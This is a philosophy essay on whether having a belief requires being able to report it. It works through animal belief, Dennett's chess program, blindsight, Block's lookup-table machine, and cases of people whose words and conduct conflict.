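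Shoemaker's argument doesn't apply to creatures without the concept of belief. They cannot introspect their beliefs as beliefs, but they don't count as self-blind, because he defines self-blindness only for creatures that have the concept. A toddler who says that the dog is in the garden, but can't yet say that she believes it, is therefore not a counterexample, and the argument gives no reason to deny that she has the belief.

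The argument also has a gap for creatures that do have the concept of belief. Premise 3 matches George's answer to "Do you believe that p?" with his answer to "Is it the case that p?", so it assumes that he can answer the second question. Suppose that George believed that p but could not report it even by answering that question. He would say "I don't know" when asked whether p, and would probably deny believing it. His answers would be consistent, and he would never say anything paradoxical. Shoemaker's argument therefore shows at most that a rational creature with the concept of belief can ascribe the belief that p to itself if it can report that p. It does not show that a creature must be able to report that p to believe it.

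### Mellor on believing and assenting

The British philosopher D. H. Mellor, in a 1978 paper called "Conscious Belief", separated believing something from assenting to it. If he is right, a person can have a belief without being in a position to report it. In outline, his reasoning was:

1. To believe that p is to be in a state that, together with one's desires, leads one to act as though p.
2. To assent to p is to believe it consciously, which means believing that one believes it.
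3. A belief and a belief about that belief are different states, and a person can have either without the other.
4. Therefore, a person can believe that p without assenting to it, and can assent to it without believing it.

Suppose a woman steps over a loose stair in the dark because she does not want to fall. She believes that the stair is loose, whether or not the thought comes to mind. If it did, Mellor would say that she had acquired a second belief, about the first.

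Premise 2 seems too demanding. Toddlers assent to things before they can say what they believe, and the thought "that stair is loose" is about a stair, not about the thinker. Mellor's defenders could give up this account of assent and say only that assenting is a conscious event while believing is a lasting state. Some philosophers draw this contrast very sharply. *The Ins and Outs of Conscious Belief* describes a dispute between Tim Crane, who argues that beliefs are never conscious, and David Pitt, who argues that they are essentially conscious. If Crane is right, a conscious judgement is at most an effect of a belief and never a belief itself.

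Even if belief and judgement are different, believing something may still require being disposed to judge it. Similarly, a glass's fragility differs from its breaking, and a fragile glass may never break, but anything fragile must be disposed to break. Smithies agrees that beliefs are not conscious experiences, but still holds that to believe something is to be disposed to judge it.

So the disagreement is about premise 1, that belief is primarily a matter of what people do. Its opponents include those who accept what *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* calls intellectualism, the view that when sincere judgement and conduct conflict, the judgement shows what the person believes. Premise 1 also needs restricting for a reason unrelated to conscious judgement. The state that registers retinal displacement helps a thirsty woman reach for a glass at the right distance. Together with her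 desire to drink, it leads her to act as though the displacement were there, but she has no belief about her retinas. Mellor could exclude this state by adding Stich's test of inferential integration, but a state could pass that test even if the person who has it could not assent to what it represents.

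## Arguments that behaviour without report is enough

Mellor's idea that beliefs combine with desires to produce actions goes back to Frank Ramsey, who worked in Cambridge in the 1920s. Ramsey described a belief as a "map by which we steer", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019). He was willing to say that a chicken believes a certain kind of caterpillar is poisonous if it stops eating them after bad experiences, even though the chicken cannot report anything. Evans would have objected, as he did about the rat, that the chicken uses its supposed belief for only one purpose. But if Ramsey was even roughly right about what beliefs are, a believer does not have to be able to talk.

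### Defining belief by action

Robert Stalnaker gave this idea its best-known modern form in 1984. Stanley, in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, quotes his definitions of belief and desire, which amount to this:

- A person believes that p if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if p, along with her other beliefs, were true.
- A person desires that p if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring p about if her beliefs were true.

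Suppose Cynthia wants a beer and walks to the fridge. If there is beer in it, and her other beliefs are true, such as that the door opens, going there will get her what she wants. Her walk is therefore some evidence that she has the disposition Stalnaker describes, and so that she believes there is beer in the fridge. She has not said anything, and the definition does not require her to be able to report the belief.

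But the same walk would also make sense if she believed the fridge was empty and wanted to prove it to her roommate. If she had given up drinking and wanted to avoid temptation, believing there was beer in the fridge might keep her out of the kitchen. We can't tell what she believes from what she does until we know what she wants. Stalnaker defines wanting in terms of believing, so his definitions wouldn't help someone who understood neither word.

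This circularity may be harmless, because it is sometimes possible to solve for two unknowns together. Ramsey showed how to do so in an essay of 1926, "Truth and Probability". He assumed that people choose whatever they think most likely to get them what they want, and he used their choices between bets to work out both how much they want things and how confident they are. In simplified form, the method is as follows:

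1. Find an event that Cynthia doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin's landing heads. She prefers a cake to an apple, but she doesn't mind whether she gets the cake on heads and the apple on tails or the other way round. Let h be her confidence in heads, and let u be how much she values each prize. Then h·u(cake) + (1 − h)·u(apple) = h·u(apple) + (1 − h)·u(cake). Since she values the prizes differently, h must be 1/2.
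2. Use the coin to measure her desires. Set u(apple) at 0 and u(cake) at 1. If she is indifferent between getting a bun and tossing the coin for the cake or the apple, the bun is worth 1/2 to her. Further comparisons fill in the rest of the scale.
3. Use the scale to measure her beliefs. Offer her the cake if there is beer in the fridge and the apple if there isn't. If she values this bet as much as a prize worth 0.9, her confidence that there is beer in the fridge is 0.9.

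Cynthia never has to say what she believes, but she has to understand the bets, and bets are easiest to explain in words. It would be hard, for example, to offer a dog a bone on condition that there is a squirrel in the oak. Ramsey also knew that his assumption about how people choose was only approximately true.

Even a long record of choices may fit some strange combinations of beliefs and desires. Cynthia's choices, for example, might fit a belief that the bottles contain vinegar and a desire for vinegar. Stalnaker excludes many such combinations by adding a causal condition, which Stanley also quotes. Under optimal conditions, a person is in the state of believing that p only if p is true, and she is in that state because of p or something that entails p. Cynthia is in her present state because she saw beer in the fridge, so we have a reason to say that her belief is about beer even before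 we know what she wants.

### Dennett's chess computer

Interpretationists ascribe beliefs and desires together. Stich (2011) explains Dennett's usual example, a chess-playing computer, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*. The computer's opponent could in principle predict its next move by tracing its electrical signals or studying its program, but in practice she asks what a good player would do in its position. She treats the computer as if it wanted to win and knew where the pieces were. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and he calls anything whose behaviour people can usefully predict this way an intentional system.

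Dennett proposes some rough principles for deciding which beliefs and desires to ascribe to a system. The interpreter should credit it with the beliefs it ought to have, given what it can perceive, what it needs to know and what has happened to it, and with the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs and the best means of meeting them. She should then expect it to do whatever would be rational given those beliefs and desires. She works out Cynthia's beliefs and desires together, looking for the combination that makes the most sense of everything Cynthia does.

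Dennett holds that a system's beliefs need not each correspond to something inside it. He imagines two robots, Ruth and Sally, that behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth goes through the same internal steps as Mary. Sally runs a quite different program, so her delays and errors may differ from Mary's, but she performs the same actions. Mary's beliefs and desires predict both robots' actions equally well, so an interpreter has equal reason to ascribe them to both. Stich points out that this view has the advantage of allowing people to share beliefs even if psychologists discovered that no two people's minds ran the same program.

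Dennett's example of a chess program is more awkward. He had heard a programmer complain that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. No line of the program contained this instruction, but the remark could have helped an opponent prepare to attack the queen. It is less clear which belief and desire the opponent should ascribe to the program. She could ascribe a desire to get the queen out for its own sake, or a desire to win and a belief that getting the queen out early helps.

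One could test this by setting the program to lose as quickly as possible. If it believed that bringing the queen out early helped a player to win, it should now keep its queen at home. If it brought the queen out anyway, this would look more like a fixed habit than the result of a belief. Dennett's stance would still be useful to an opponent in ordinary games, but predictions based on that belief would hold only when the program was trying to win.

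Fellows, in *Animal Belief*, objects that treating a dog as a believer may be the best way to explain its behaviour even if it doesn't literally have beliefs. Davidson made a similar point about the heat-seeking missile. This is a good reason not to conclude much from a few successful predictions. But someone who thinks the missile wants to destroy an aeroplane will soon make mistakes if she expects it to pursue this goal by other means, such as waiting until the pilot has landed. If, in many new situations, an animal kept doing what its supposed beliefs and desires would lead one to expect, it would be harder to maintain that the explanation was merely useful.

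### Whether anyone can say what a dog believes

Malcolm's dog, which barks up a tree that the squirrel isn't in, seems to meet Stalnaker's definition of belief. The dog wants to catch the squirrel, and waiting under that tree would be a sensible way to do it if the squirrel were there. Stalnaker's causal condition also allows for the mistake, because with a clearer view the dog would have been in this state only if the squirrel had gone up that tree.

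Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, presents the case for animal belief before raising a problem. We explain what people do by supposing that they get beliefs from perception and inference, and that these beliefs combine with their desires to produce actions. We can explain a dog's behaviour in the same way. Fido may believe that his master will open the door if he scratches at it, and that he can reach a bone once the door is open, and so infer that scratching will get him the bone. Humans are closely related to other animals, so Stich thinks it would be remarkable if a theory without beliefs could explain what dogs do but could not be adapted to people.

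The problem is to say exactly what Fido believes. He watches his master bury a bone in the yard and then digs in the right place, so we say he believes that a meaty bone is buried there. But Fido knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale. He might happily chew a plastic bone covered in flavoured soy protein, and nobody could explain to him how it differed from a real one. We would hesitate to say that a human this incurably ignorant had any beliefs about bones. The same argument applies to meat, yards and burying.

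The Australian philosopher David Armstrong thought we don't yet know enough about dogs to say exactly what they believe. In his view, when we say that a dog believes its master is at the door, we use our own words to pick out the master and the door. The dog has its own concepts of them, which psychologists might identify after generations of work. Stich replies that identifying these concepts would not help. Suppose psychologists found the exact combination of shapes, textures and chemicals that makes a dog named Fido respond to something as a bone. It would be even less plausible to say Fido believes that an object with that chemical composition is in front of him. According to Stich, we can state the content of someone's belief only if they share many related beliefs with us, and Fido would still not share them however closely we studied him.

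Stich decides that our ordinary concept of belief leaves open whether animals like Fido have beliefs, and he ends with a paraphrase of his young son's answer: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." He points out that a scientist in the distant future might have theories that we cannot express, and that it would be absurd to deny that she believed them. But if nobody can state the content of a belief, it is hard to say when the belief is true or whether an inference from it is rational. Yet if a state counts as a belief only when its owner thinks much as we do, the category would be of little use to a science of behaviour.

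Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, reply that people don't describe one another's beliefs exactly either. In one example, a boy comes home crying after his first day with a new teacher, Ms Sanchez. His mother says he thinks that the new Mexican teacher is too strict. This explains his crying even if he doesn't know that Ms Sanchez is Mexican. No two people have all the same beliefs, so if describing a belief required a perfect match, nobody could say what anyone else believed. Stich asks only for enough similarity, but Starzak and Newen object that he assumes we know how much is enough.

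Whether we should say that Fido believes there is a bone buried there seems to depend on what we are trying to explain. The belief explains why he digs in that spot. Attributing it to him would mislead someone who expected him to reject a plastic bone, but we could warn her that he can't tell the difference. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001) draws on theories that do not treat contents as sentences, including Stalnaker's view that a content is a set of possible worlds. On that view, we could describe Fido's belief by specifying which possible situations fit it, including some with plastic bones. But the problem with mathematical beliefs would return, because Fido would have to believe that 112 is not divisible by 3.

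Language still makes it much easier to find out what someone believes. A woman can tell us that she wants a real bone for an anatomy class, while finding out what Fido takes a bone to be might require a long series of experiments. Fido may not draw some of the distinctions we do, which would make his belief less specific than ours but wouldn't show that he had none.

### Children who look one way and answer another

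Where young children look can conflict with what they say. In 1994, the psychologists Wendy Clements and Josef Perner told children a story about Sam, a mouse who left some cheese in a box near one of two mouse holes and went to sleep. While he slept, another mouse moved the cheese to a box near the other hole. When Sam woke up and wanted his cheese, the experimenter wondered aloud where he would look, and the researchers recorded which hole each child watched. The experimenter then asked the child directly. Many children of about three looked towards the hole near the empty box, where Sam should appear if he thought the cheese was still there, but said that he would go to the box that now held the cheese.

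If looking were enough for belief, these children would believe that Sam was about to appear by the empty box, although they denied it. But a glance is weak evidence, since a child might look there because she remembers Sam putting his cheese in that box, without having any view about what he thinks. Her answer is not conclusive either, since she might take the question to be about where Sam ought to look. Later experiments seemed to show that infants too young to discuss the story also anticipate what a person with a false belief will do, but researchers who repeated several of them did not get the same results.

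Even if the findings about looking were secure, we would need to know what else the child could do with the information. Suppose she hid beside the hole she had been watching to surprise Sam, or put food there for him. If she did things like this while still saying that he would go to the other box, we would have good reason to think she believed, at least partly, that he would come out from the hole she had been watching. But if the information affected only her eye movements, it would be more like the information her visual system uses to judge distance.

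### What blindsight patients do with what they deny seeing

People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but they can answer some questions about what is there if someone makes them guess. Aizawa's *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes CLT, a man whom Fendrich, Wessinger and Gazzaniga studied in 1992. He had lost sight in most of the left half of his visual field after a stroke. The researchers played him two tones and flashed a small black circle three times during one of them. They tracked his eyes to control where in his visual field the circle appeared, and he had to say which tone it had accompanied. When the circle was on the right, he was correct more than 95% of the time. When it was on the left, he insisted that he "never saw anything", but in one small area there he still did significantly better than chance.

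Aizawa suggests that CLT has beliefs about the circle in a loose sense, even though CLT doesn't endorse them. In the same discussion, Daniel Weiskopf says he thinks CLT is only guessing, and someone who guesses that a coin will land heads doesn't thereby believe that it will. Aizawa answers that, unlike the coin guesser, CLT is right more often than chance. Weiskopf replies that CLT still has no more confidence in his answers than the coin guesser has in hers.

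Weiskopf seems to have the stronger argument. CLT's accuracy shows that information about the circle influences his answer, but the men in Hess's experiment were also influenced in their choices by pupils they had not noticed. CLT names the correct tone, so in one sense he can say when the circle appeared. But he offers this as a guess, and a person reports a belief only when she says something because she takes it to be true.

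It also matters what a patient does without being asked. CLT chose a tone because the experiment required him to. Patients with blindsight generally need such prompting, and a thirsty patient would not usually reach for a glass of water in the blind part of her visual field. On Stalnaker's definition, we would expect her to reach for the glass if she believed it was there. There are some exceptions. One man, known as TN, walked along a cluttered corridor without hitting the obstacles, although he was not aware of seeing them. But avoiding obstacles is only one use of the information. His state would be more like belief if he also asked someone to clear the corridor, or went back to fetch one of the boxes when he needed something to stand on.

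Blindsight isn't a good example of belief without report. The patients don't accept the visual information as true, and they also don't use it in most of the ways people use their beliefs. A dispositionalist can therefore deny that they believe it without appealing to what they say.

### The paralysed believer and the lookup table

A woman who is completely paralysed may believe that it is raining, though she cannot fetch an umbrella or say a word. Dispositionalists usually answer that a disposition shows itself only in suitable conditions. The woman would take an umbrella if she could move and wanted to go out. Schwitzgebel treats physical incapacity as an excuse for not acting, much as a frozen river does not refute the generalisation that rivers wear away the outer bank at a bend. He doubts that any general rule separates good excuses from bad ones, but a failure to act counts less against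 belief if it has a limited cause and the rest of the pattern of dispositions remains.

This answer works well for a woman who might recover. It is less convincing for a creature that has never been able to move, since it is hard to say what that creature would do with a working body. Schwitzgebel can still appeal to its dispositions to think and feel: it might be surprised to learn that the sun was shining, or infer that the ground outside was wet. But then these dispositions, not its behaviour, would make it a believer. Someone who thinks that belief requires report faces a similar difficulty, because the paralysed woman cannot report anything either. They must appeal to what she would say if she could, or to her silent awareness that it is raining.

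Ned Block described the opposite case in 1981, a machine that converses intelligently but seems to have no beliefs. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Each time somebody types a remark, the machine looks up a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. If there are 100 sensible things a person might type at each of ten turns, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of remarks, and the machine needs a suitable reply stored for each. It might discuss the weather as well as anyone, but all the intelligence in its answers would come from the programmers who wrote them.

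Dennett has replied that nobody could build Block's machine because its lookup table would be far too large. That is true, so the example gives us no reason to suspect that other people work this way. But if having a belief is just behaving in the right way, the machine would have beliefs if it existed. A defender of the behavioural account who denies this needs to say what the machine lacks.

Pettit thinks the account almost certainly has to require that a believer's dispositions are organised in a certain way, and cites Block in support. In Cynthia's case, this might mean that the single observation that her roommate has taken the last beer changes what she will say to a guest, where she will look for a drink and what she will buy at the shop. Block's machine has a separate entry for each reply, and its programmers could alter one without affecting any other. A philosopher who adds this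 requirement can no longer say that only behaviour matters, but he need not accept that Cynthia stores a sentence for each belief, since a map or a network might also organise her dispositions this way.

The example of the machine does not support the view that belief requires report, because the machine would easily meet that requirement and so must lack something else. If someone asked it whether it was raining, it could say yes, and it could even print "I believe that it is raining".

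### What stored representations explain

Curry (2023) describes a renewed dispute between "superficial" theories of belief, which identify beliefs with patterns of action, thought and feeling, and "deep" ones. Representationalists, who hold deep theories, object that dispositionalists describe what believers do but do not explain it.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue in *Against dispositionalism* that representationalists can explain why someone who can believe that tigers have stripes can also deny it or hope that it is true. On the representationalist view, all these attitudes use the same mental representation in different ways. They also suggest that Lewis could have kept his inconsistent beliefs about Nassau Street because he stored them separately and used them at different times. Some dispositionalists also say that beliefs form fragments, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think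 that without separate stores this merely restates that people can be inconsistent.

Another example is a person who gradually forgets someone's name over her lifetime. At some stage she may fail to recall it but still recognise it when she hears it. Schwitzgebel thinks there may then be no clear answer to whether she still believes that this is the person's name. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish losing a representation from losing access to it. If she recognises the name, her mind still stores it, and she has lost only one way of retrieving it. Psychologists can test recall and recognition separately to find out whether she has lost the representation or only some access to it.

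A dispositionalist can accept most of this. Schwitzgebel compares belief with personality traits such as being hot-tempered. A hot-tempered man gets angry at minor provocations, and scientists may discover what in his brain makes him like this. It doesn't follow that being hot-tempered consists in having that kind of brain, since a man with a different brain could be just as hot-tempered. Similarly, stored representations may explain why Cynthia has the dispositions that make up her belief, but they need not be the belief itself.

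This seems a reasonable reply to the charge that dispositionalists leave things unexplained, provided they do not also deny that the representations exist. But it leaves them with less to say about why some dispositions go together. If Cynthia's actions, inferences and feelings about the beer all change when one representation changes, it is natural to think that we were referring to that representation when we talked about her belief. The case for thinking so would be weaker if many representations, some of them on quite different subjects, jointly produced the change.

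Neither result would show that a believer must be able to report her beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that some mental systems can access a stored representation while others cannot, and the systems that control speech may be among those that cannot. A representationalist can therefore accept that a believer has beliefs she cannot report, as long as the representations play the right role elsewhere in her mind.

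### Using information for different goals

Some animals behave in ways that look intelligent but depend on a fixed response. Starzak and Newen mention ants that carry dead members of the colony out of the nest. The smell of oleic acid triggers this behaviour, so we can predict what an ant will do just from knowing that it has detected the smell. Knowing that Harry believes the sun is shining is not enough to predict what he will do. He may go to the beach because he wants a tan or stay at home because he fears skin cancer.

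The ability to learn does not by itself remove this difference. When a predator approaches its nest on foot, a piping plover pretends to have a broken wing, lures the predator away and then flies off. Plovers can learn that a particular person who has come near the nest without attacking is harmless. But this learning affects only when a plover performs the display. If it identifies something as a predator in this situation, it always responds with the same display.

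Starzak and Newen therefore require more than successful behaviour. An animal with beliefs must be able to use the same information in different ways, including new ones, depending on what it wants and what other information it has. It must also be able to remember and classify what it learns, and to revise its states in response to new evidence. These abilities come in degrees, and an animal may have them for some subjects and not others. Vervet monkeys, for example, have a particular kind of escape for each of eagles, snakes and leopards, but they use information about social relations for many purposes. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), which presents this work to the public, lists chimpanzees, some dogs, scrub jays and crows among the animals that have beliefs.

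The state that registers retinal displacement fails the new conditions, since a person can't combine it with her other information to pursue a new goal. The chess program also fails them if it brings its queen out early whatever its goal. Malcolm's dog would come closer to meeting them if it saw the squirrel jump to another tree and ran there to wait, and if it kept away from the tree on a day when it was frightened of squirrels. Researchers can look for such behaviour without any report from the animal, and Starzak and Newen argue that researchers can establish that an animal has beliefs before they know exactly what it believes.

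Pettit's practical conception of belief still requires some capacity for language. On this conception, someone who believes that p acts as if p and is disposed to reason in a way that fits p, but need not be disposed to judge that p. For example, a woman might always treat a promise as a reason to do what she promised, without being ready to assent to any principle about promises. But Pettit takes reasoning to involve considering whether to judge that something is so, and to judge is to assent to a sentence. A creature with practical beliefs must therefore be able to assent to some things, though not to everything it believes. Pettit introduces this conception to explain how philosophers can articulate what people already believe, and he allows for behavioural beliefs that do not involve this kind of reasoning.

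If a believer must be able to use information for different goals, then a speaker's inability to report that p is evidence against her believing it, even on an account of belief that never mentions report. A speaker may want to tell a friend the truth, and if she can use the information that p to find food, avoid danger and deceive a rival, but not to answer the friend's question, she can't use it for one of her goals. The same inability is not evidence against a dog's believing that p, because answering questions is not among a dog's goals. But reporting is only one use of the information, and if the speaker used it freely for everything else, a defender of this account would have little reason to deny that she believed that p.

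## People who say one thing and act on another

Animals act on information they cannot report, and blindsight patients answer questions without believing their answers. An adult may also sincerely say that p and then act as though p were false. Her report and her conduct suggest different beliefs, so a theory of belief needs an account of how much each counts. Philosophers have argued about this mainly through three cases.

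### The skywalk, the professor and the bridge

In March 2007, a horseshoe-shaped glass walkway opened at the Grand Canyon, extending 70 feet from the rim, about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) quotes a newspaper's description of a visitor who clutched the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other. Gendler thinks people who walk out to the middle are sure the glass will hold, since otherwise they would not step onto it. They will say it is safe, but they may still tremble, sweat and hurry to get off.

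In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes two imaginary people. One, Juliet, is a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and often argues, sincerely, that all races are equally intelligent. But the black students in a new class never look bright to her. A good comment from one of them surprises her more than the same comment from a white or Asian student would, though her black students make good comments just as often. Her bias affects her grading, and on a hiring committee she needs more evidence to accept that a black applicant is intelligent. She may know all this about herself and try to resist it.

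Ben reads an email saying that the bridge he takes to work will close for a month, and realises at once that he must go another way. But on each of the next two mornings he drives towards the bridge. He also forgets to allow extra time, and he persuades his spouse to fetch the dry cleaning, although his new route goes past the cleaner's.

The skywalk visitor's conduct conflicts with her words much less than Juliet's does. She walks out onto the glass, and only her trembling doesn't fit the belief that she is safe. For this reason, Schwitzgebel accepts that a man trembling on a glass floor believes it will support him, though he doesn't think Juliet and Ben fully believe what they say. So the same verdict may not suit all three cases. Albahari (2014), in *Alief or Belief?*, suggests that even two people on a glass platform may need different verdicts if one has a phobia of heights and the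 other is merely hesitant.

### Believing what one says

Intellectualists hold that all three people believe what they say, so they need another explanation for the trembling, the biased grading and the wrong turning. Gendler attributes such behaviour to a kind of mental state she calls "alief".

She argues for it by ruling out more familiar explanations. In one example, she flew to Baltimore without her wallet and borrowed cash from a friend. While telling him how much this helped because she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for it to put the money in. She wasn't deceiving him or herself, and she had no doubt about where the wallet was. She also hadn't forgotten that she didn't have it, because she was talking about it as she searched. In an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues, people ate some fudge and then saw two more pieces, one shaped like a disc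 and the other like dog faeces. They knew that the ingredients were identical but were reluctant to eat the piece shaped like faeces.

Gendler defines an alief as a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, linked by association. On the skywalk, these are the appearance of a cliff edge, fear, and starting to back away. The sight of the drop triggers all three, whatever the visitor thinks about the glass. By contrast, her belief that the glass will hold affects her actions only when combined with a desire.

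Gendler's main reason for saying that the visitor believes only what she judges is that belief responds to evidence. Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, quotes a later paper in which Gendler says that beliefs change when the evidence changes, while aliefs change when habits do. If an engineer told the visitor that the glass had cracked, she would immediately stop saying it was safe. If he told her instead that it was twice as strong as she had thought, she might go on trembling just as much. Belief is supposed to track the truth, so her judgement seems to be the better candidate for her belief. Helton points out, however, that philosophers usually assume, and rarely argue, that beliefs must respond to evidence, even though people often form beliefs on very poor evidence or keep them despite excellent evidence against them.

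The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman adds that we treat such people as believing what they say. Nobody would call Ben ignorant or try to convince him by argument that the bridge is closed. Schwitzgebel replies that other reactions support the opposite conclusion. Ben may scold himself for stupidly thinking the bridge was open. We can praise Juliet for assessing the research well, but not for having deep egalitarian convictions.

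Gendler observes that her subjects would not only state their beliefs but also bet in line with them, and that their behaviour as a whole fits those beliefs. This is true of the skywalk visitor, and of Gendler herself, who did borrow the money. It is doubtful in Juliet's case, because if she had to bet on which of two unfamiliar students would write the better essay, she might well choose the white one. So Gendler's account works well for the skywalk, but partly because the visitor's conduct also indicates that she believes she is safe.

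### Believing what one acts on

David Hunter holds that people can have beliefs they judge to be false. He compares them to a smoker who wants a cigarette but rejects that desire as not part of what he really values. On this view, Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent, though she is alienated from that belief. The best argument for this verdict is that we ascribe beliefs to help predict how people will act. Juliet's students, colleagues and job applicants need to know how she will treat them, and she spends much more time dealing with people than debating research. Schwitzgebel says that if he had to choose between the two beliefs, he would ascribe the racist one for this reason.

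Hunter defines believing that p as being disposed to act and react in ways that would achieve one's goals if p were true, and Juliet only partly fits this definition. She argues for equality, is shocked by openly racist remarks and sometimes makes an effort to interpret her black students' comments generously. Rejecting a claim as false is also a way of not treating it as true. Schwitzgebel concludes that anyone alienated from a belief in Hunter's sense has it only partly.

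In *The Limits of the Doxastic*, Crane and Farkas (2022) object that conduct depends on much more than belief. A man who keeps inviting other men to conferences may be convinced that women are equally able but feel more comfortable with men. Juliet might choose white students for special meetings because she finds them more appealing. This would still be unjust, but it wouldn't show that she thinks black students are less intelligent.

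Preference may explain many real cases of discrimination, but it does not explain Juliet's surprise. Someone who merely likes white students better has no reason to be surprised when a black student writes an excellent essay. Juliet is surprised because of what she expected, and expecting something is much closer to believing it than to preferring it.

### Believing both

If we knew only Juliet's arguments about the research, we would say without hesitation that she believed in equality, but if we knew only her grading, her hiring decisions and her surprise, we would say that she believed the opposite. Keith Frankish, in a commentary on *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, concludes that she has both beliefs. Brie Gertler seems to have taken a similar view of such cases.

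On this view, Juliet is inconsistent, as David Lewis was about Nassau Street. But Lewis only had to put his beliefs together to see that one of them must be wrong, while Juliet may already have compared her considered view with her reactions and still be biased. Anyone who says that she has contradictory beliefs therefore has to explain why noticing the contradiction doesn't remove it. Schwitzgebel also finds it unhelpful to say that she believes both things without saying in what respects she believes each. It is like calling a computer both reliable and unreliable without saying when it crashes.

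Darrell Rowbottom avoids the contradiction by supposing that a person's confidence changes with the situation. On this view, when Ben reads the email he is confident that the bridge is closed, and he loses this confidence on the road. That seems natural for Ben, but Juliet's two attitudes can be active at the same time. She may read a black student's essay in defence of racial equality, agree with its conclusion, and give it too low a mark. The view also leaves unclear what she believes while mowing the lawn and thinking about neither race nor her students.

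### In between

Schwitzgebel holds that Juliet neither fully believes that the races are equally intelligent nor simply fails to believe it. If a belief is a cluster of dispositions, a person may have only some of them, and there is no sharp point at which she has enough to count as believing. Many other words, such as "honest", work the same way. Suppose a woman called Villia is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. Calling her simply honest or simply dishonest would be misleading, but once we have said when she lies, there is no further question about whether she is honest.

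A simple answer may still be good enough for a particular purpose. If we want to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can say she believes the races are equally intelligent. If a black student asks a friend whether to take Juliet's class, the friend can fairly answer that Juliet doesn't think black people are as smart as white people.

Other theories of belief also allow for such cases. A state may have only some of the causes and effects that functionalists consider typical of a belief, and a stored representation may play only part of the role that representationalists require. Representationalists' talk of a "belief box" suggests that each representation is either in the box or out of it, but Schwitzgebel attributes this implication to the metaphor rather than the theory.

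Ben's case raises a difficulty for this view. His wife might say, "You know the bridge is closed", and she would seem to be right. Most epistemologists think that knowing something requires believing it, which would mean that Ben fully believes the bridge is closed. Schwitzgebel rejects this principle because he treats knowledge as a capacity and belief as a tendency. Ben is able to use what he read about the bridge but doesn't tend to, so he can know that it is closed without fully believing it. This is a fair description of Ben, but it means giving up a principle that most accounts of knowledge include.

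### Whether judgements respond better than habits

Jack Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, attacks the argument from evidence, which he sets out like this:

1. All beliefs are appropriately sensitive to evidence.
2. Only the states behind speech and conscious judgement are appropriately sensitive to evidence.
3. Therefore, all beliefs are states of this kind.

He considers four things "appropriately" might mean. A belief might have to respond to all evidence, respond in a unified and systematic way, change immediately, or merely respond to some evidence. He argues that the states behind speech don't meet any of the first three standards. Bob, a baseball fielder, can't say where the ball will land but runs to the right place, so what he sees affects where he runs but not what he would say. Rich, who eats meat, ignores every description of how cruel the meat industry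 is but would change his mind if he visited a slaughterhouse. Sam, a teenager, listens to his friends about the job market but not to his family when they tell him the same thing. Thomas has to read a proof about the sizes of infinity several times before he believes its conclusion.

Marley-Payne thinks that feelings and habits can meet the fourth standard, the only one left. The skywalk visitor might stop trembling if she jumped up and down and saw that the glass held. Ben turns back when he sees the diversion signs, and after a few mistakes he may stop taking the old route. Reflection can also make judgements worse. In one experiment, basketball experts who analysed their reasons before predicting the outcome of a game were less accurate on the whole than those who did not.

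Marley-Payne makes a similar case about inferential integration. Asked for a four-letter English word ending in "eny", a person may fail to think of one, though she can spell "deny" as soon as someone says it. So people cannot always combine the beliefs they can report. Some states that people don't put into words do combine well. In the 2006 Wimbledon final, Roger Federer hit three backhands down the line to keep Rafael Nadal on one side of the court, then two hard shots to the other side, which set up the winning return. Federer used what he knew about Nadal, his own abilities and the position of the ball, with no time to deliberate consciously. In Marley-Payne's version of the bridge case, Ben takes his dry cleaning with him because the old route passes the cleaner's, and makes a detour if he wants a bagel.

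Most of these people are imaginary, and they show at most that neither kind of state responds perfectly. Judgements might still respond much better than the other kind. In his commentary on the paper, Schwitzgebel agrees with Marley-Payne's conclusion but leaves this possibility open, adding that intellectualists now have to say exactly what the difference is.

Bob also seems a poor example of a believer. If someone offered him a prize if the ball landed beyond a certain line, he could not say whether he would win until he had nearly reached the spot where it would land. The information guides his running and little else. Ben is a better example because he uses the old route to plan his errands.

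### Two systems or many tasks

Frankish agrees with much of this but rejects the contrast between what people say and what they do. Juliet's bias may affect her speech, as when she remarks that a particular student isn't very bright. Her considered view may affect her actions, leading her to campaign for fairer grading procedures and willingly follow them. Frankish thinks the two states differ in how they guide her. Her considered view guides her when she calls it to mind, while her bias works by default, without her thinking of it.

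This seems right, and it affects how much we can learn from a report. Asking Juliet whether the races are equally intelligent makes her reflect, so her answer is good evidence of what guides her when she reflects but poor evidence of what guides her the rest of the time. Her unguarded remarks about individual students are better evidence of the latter, although they are also things she says.

Frankish suggests that the two beliefs coexist because they belong to partly separate systems of reasoning. Reflective beliefs generally respond better to what people are told and change faster. An argument is therefore more likely to change Juliet's considered view than her bias, and a friend who wants her to act on that view should advise her to stop and think.

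Marley-Payne replies that two systems are too few. He imagines Maya, who finds her way around Brussels using a mental image she cannot fully describe, and Malcolm, a businessman whose snap judgements of people are more accurate than his considered ones. He proposes that people believe things relative to tasks. Relative to answering questions, Ben might then believe that the bridge is closed, but relative to driving to work, he might believe that it is open.

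This fits the cases, but it makes ascribing beliefs less useful. Normally, knowing what someone believes lets us predict what she will do in situations where we haven't observed her. If Ben may have a different belief for each task, then knowing how he answers questions and how he drives tells us little about what he will do when his spouse mentions the dry cleaning.

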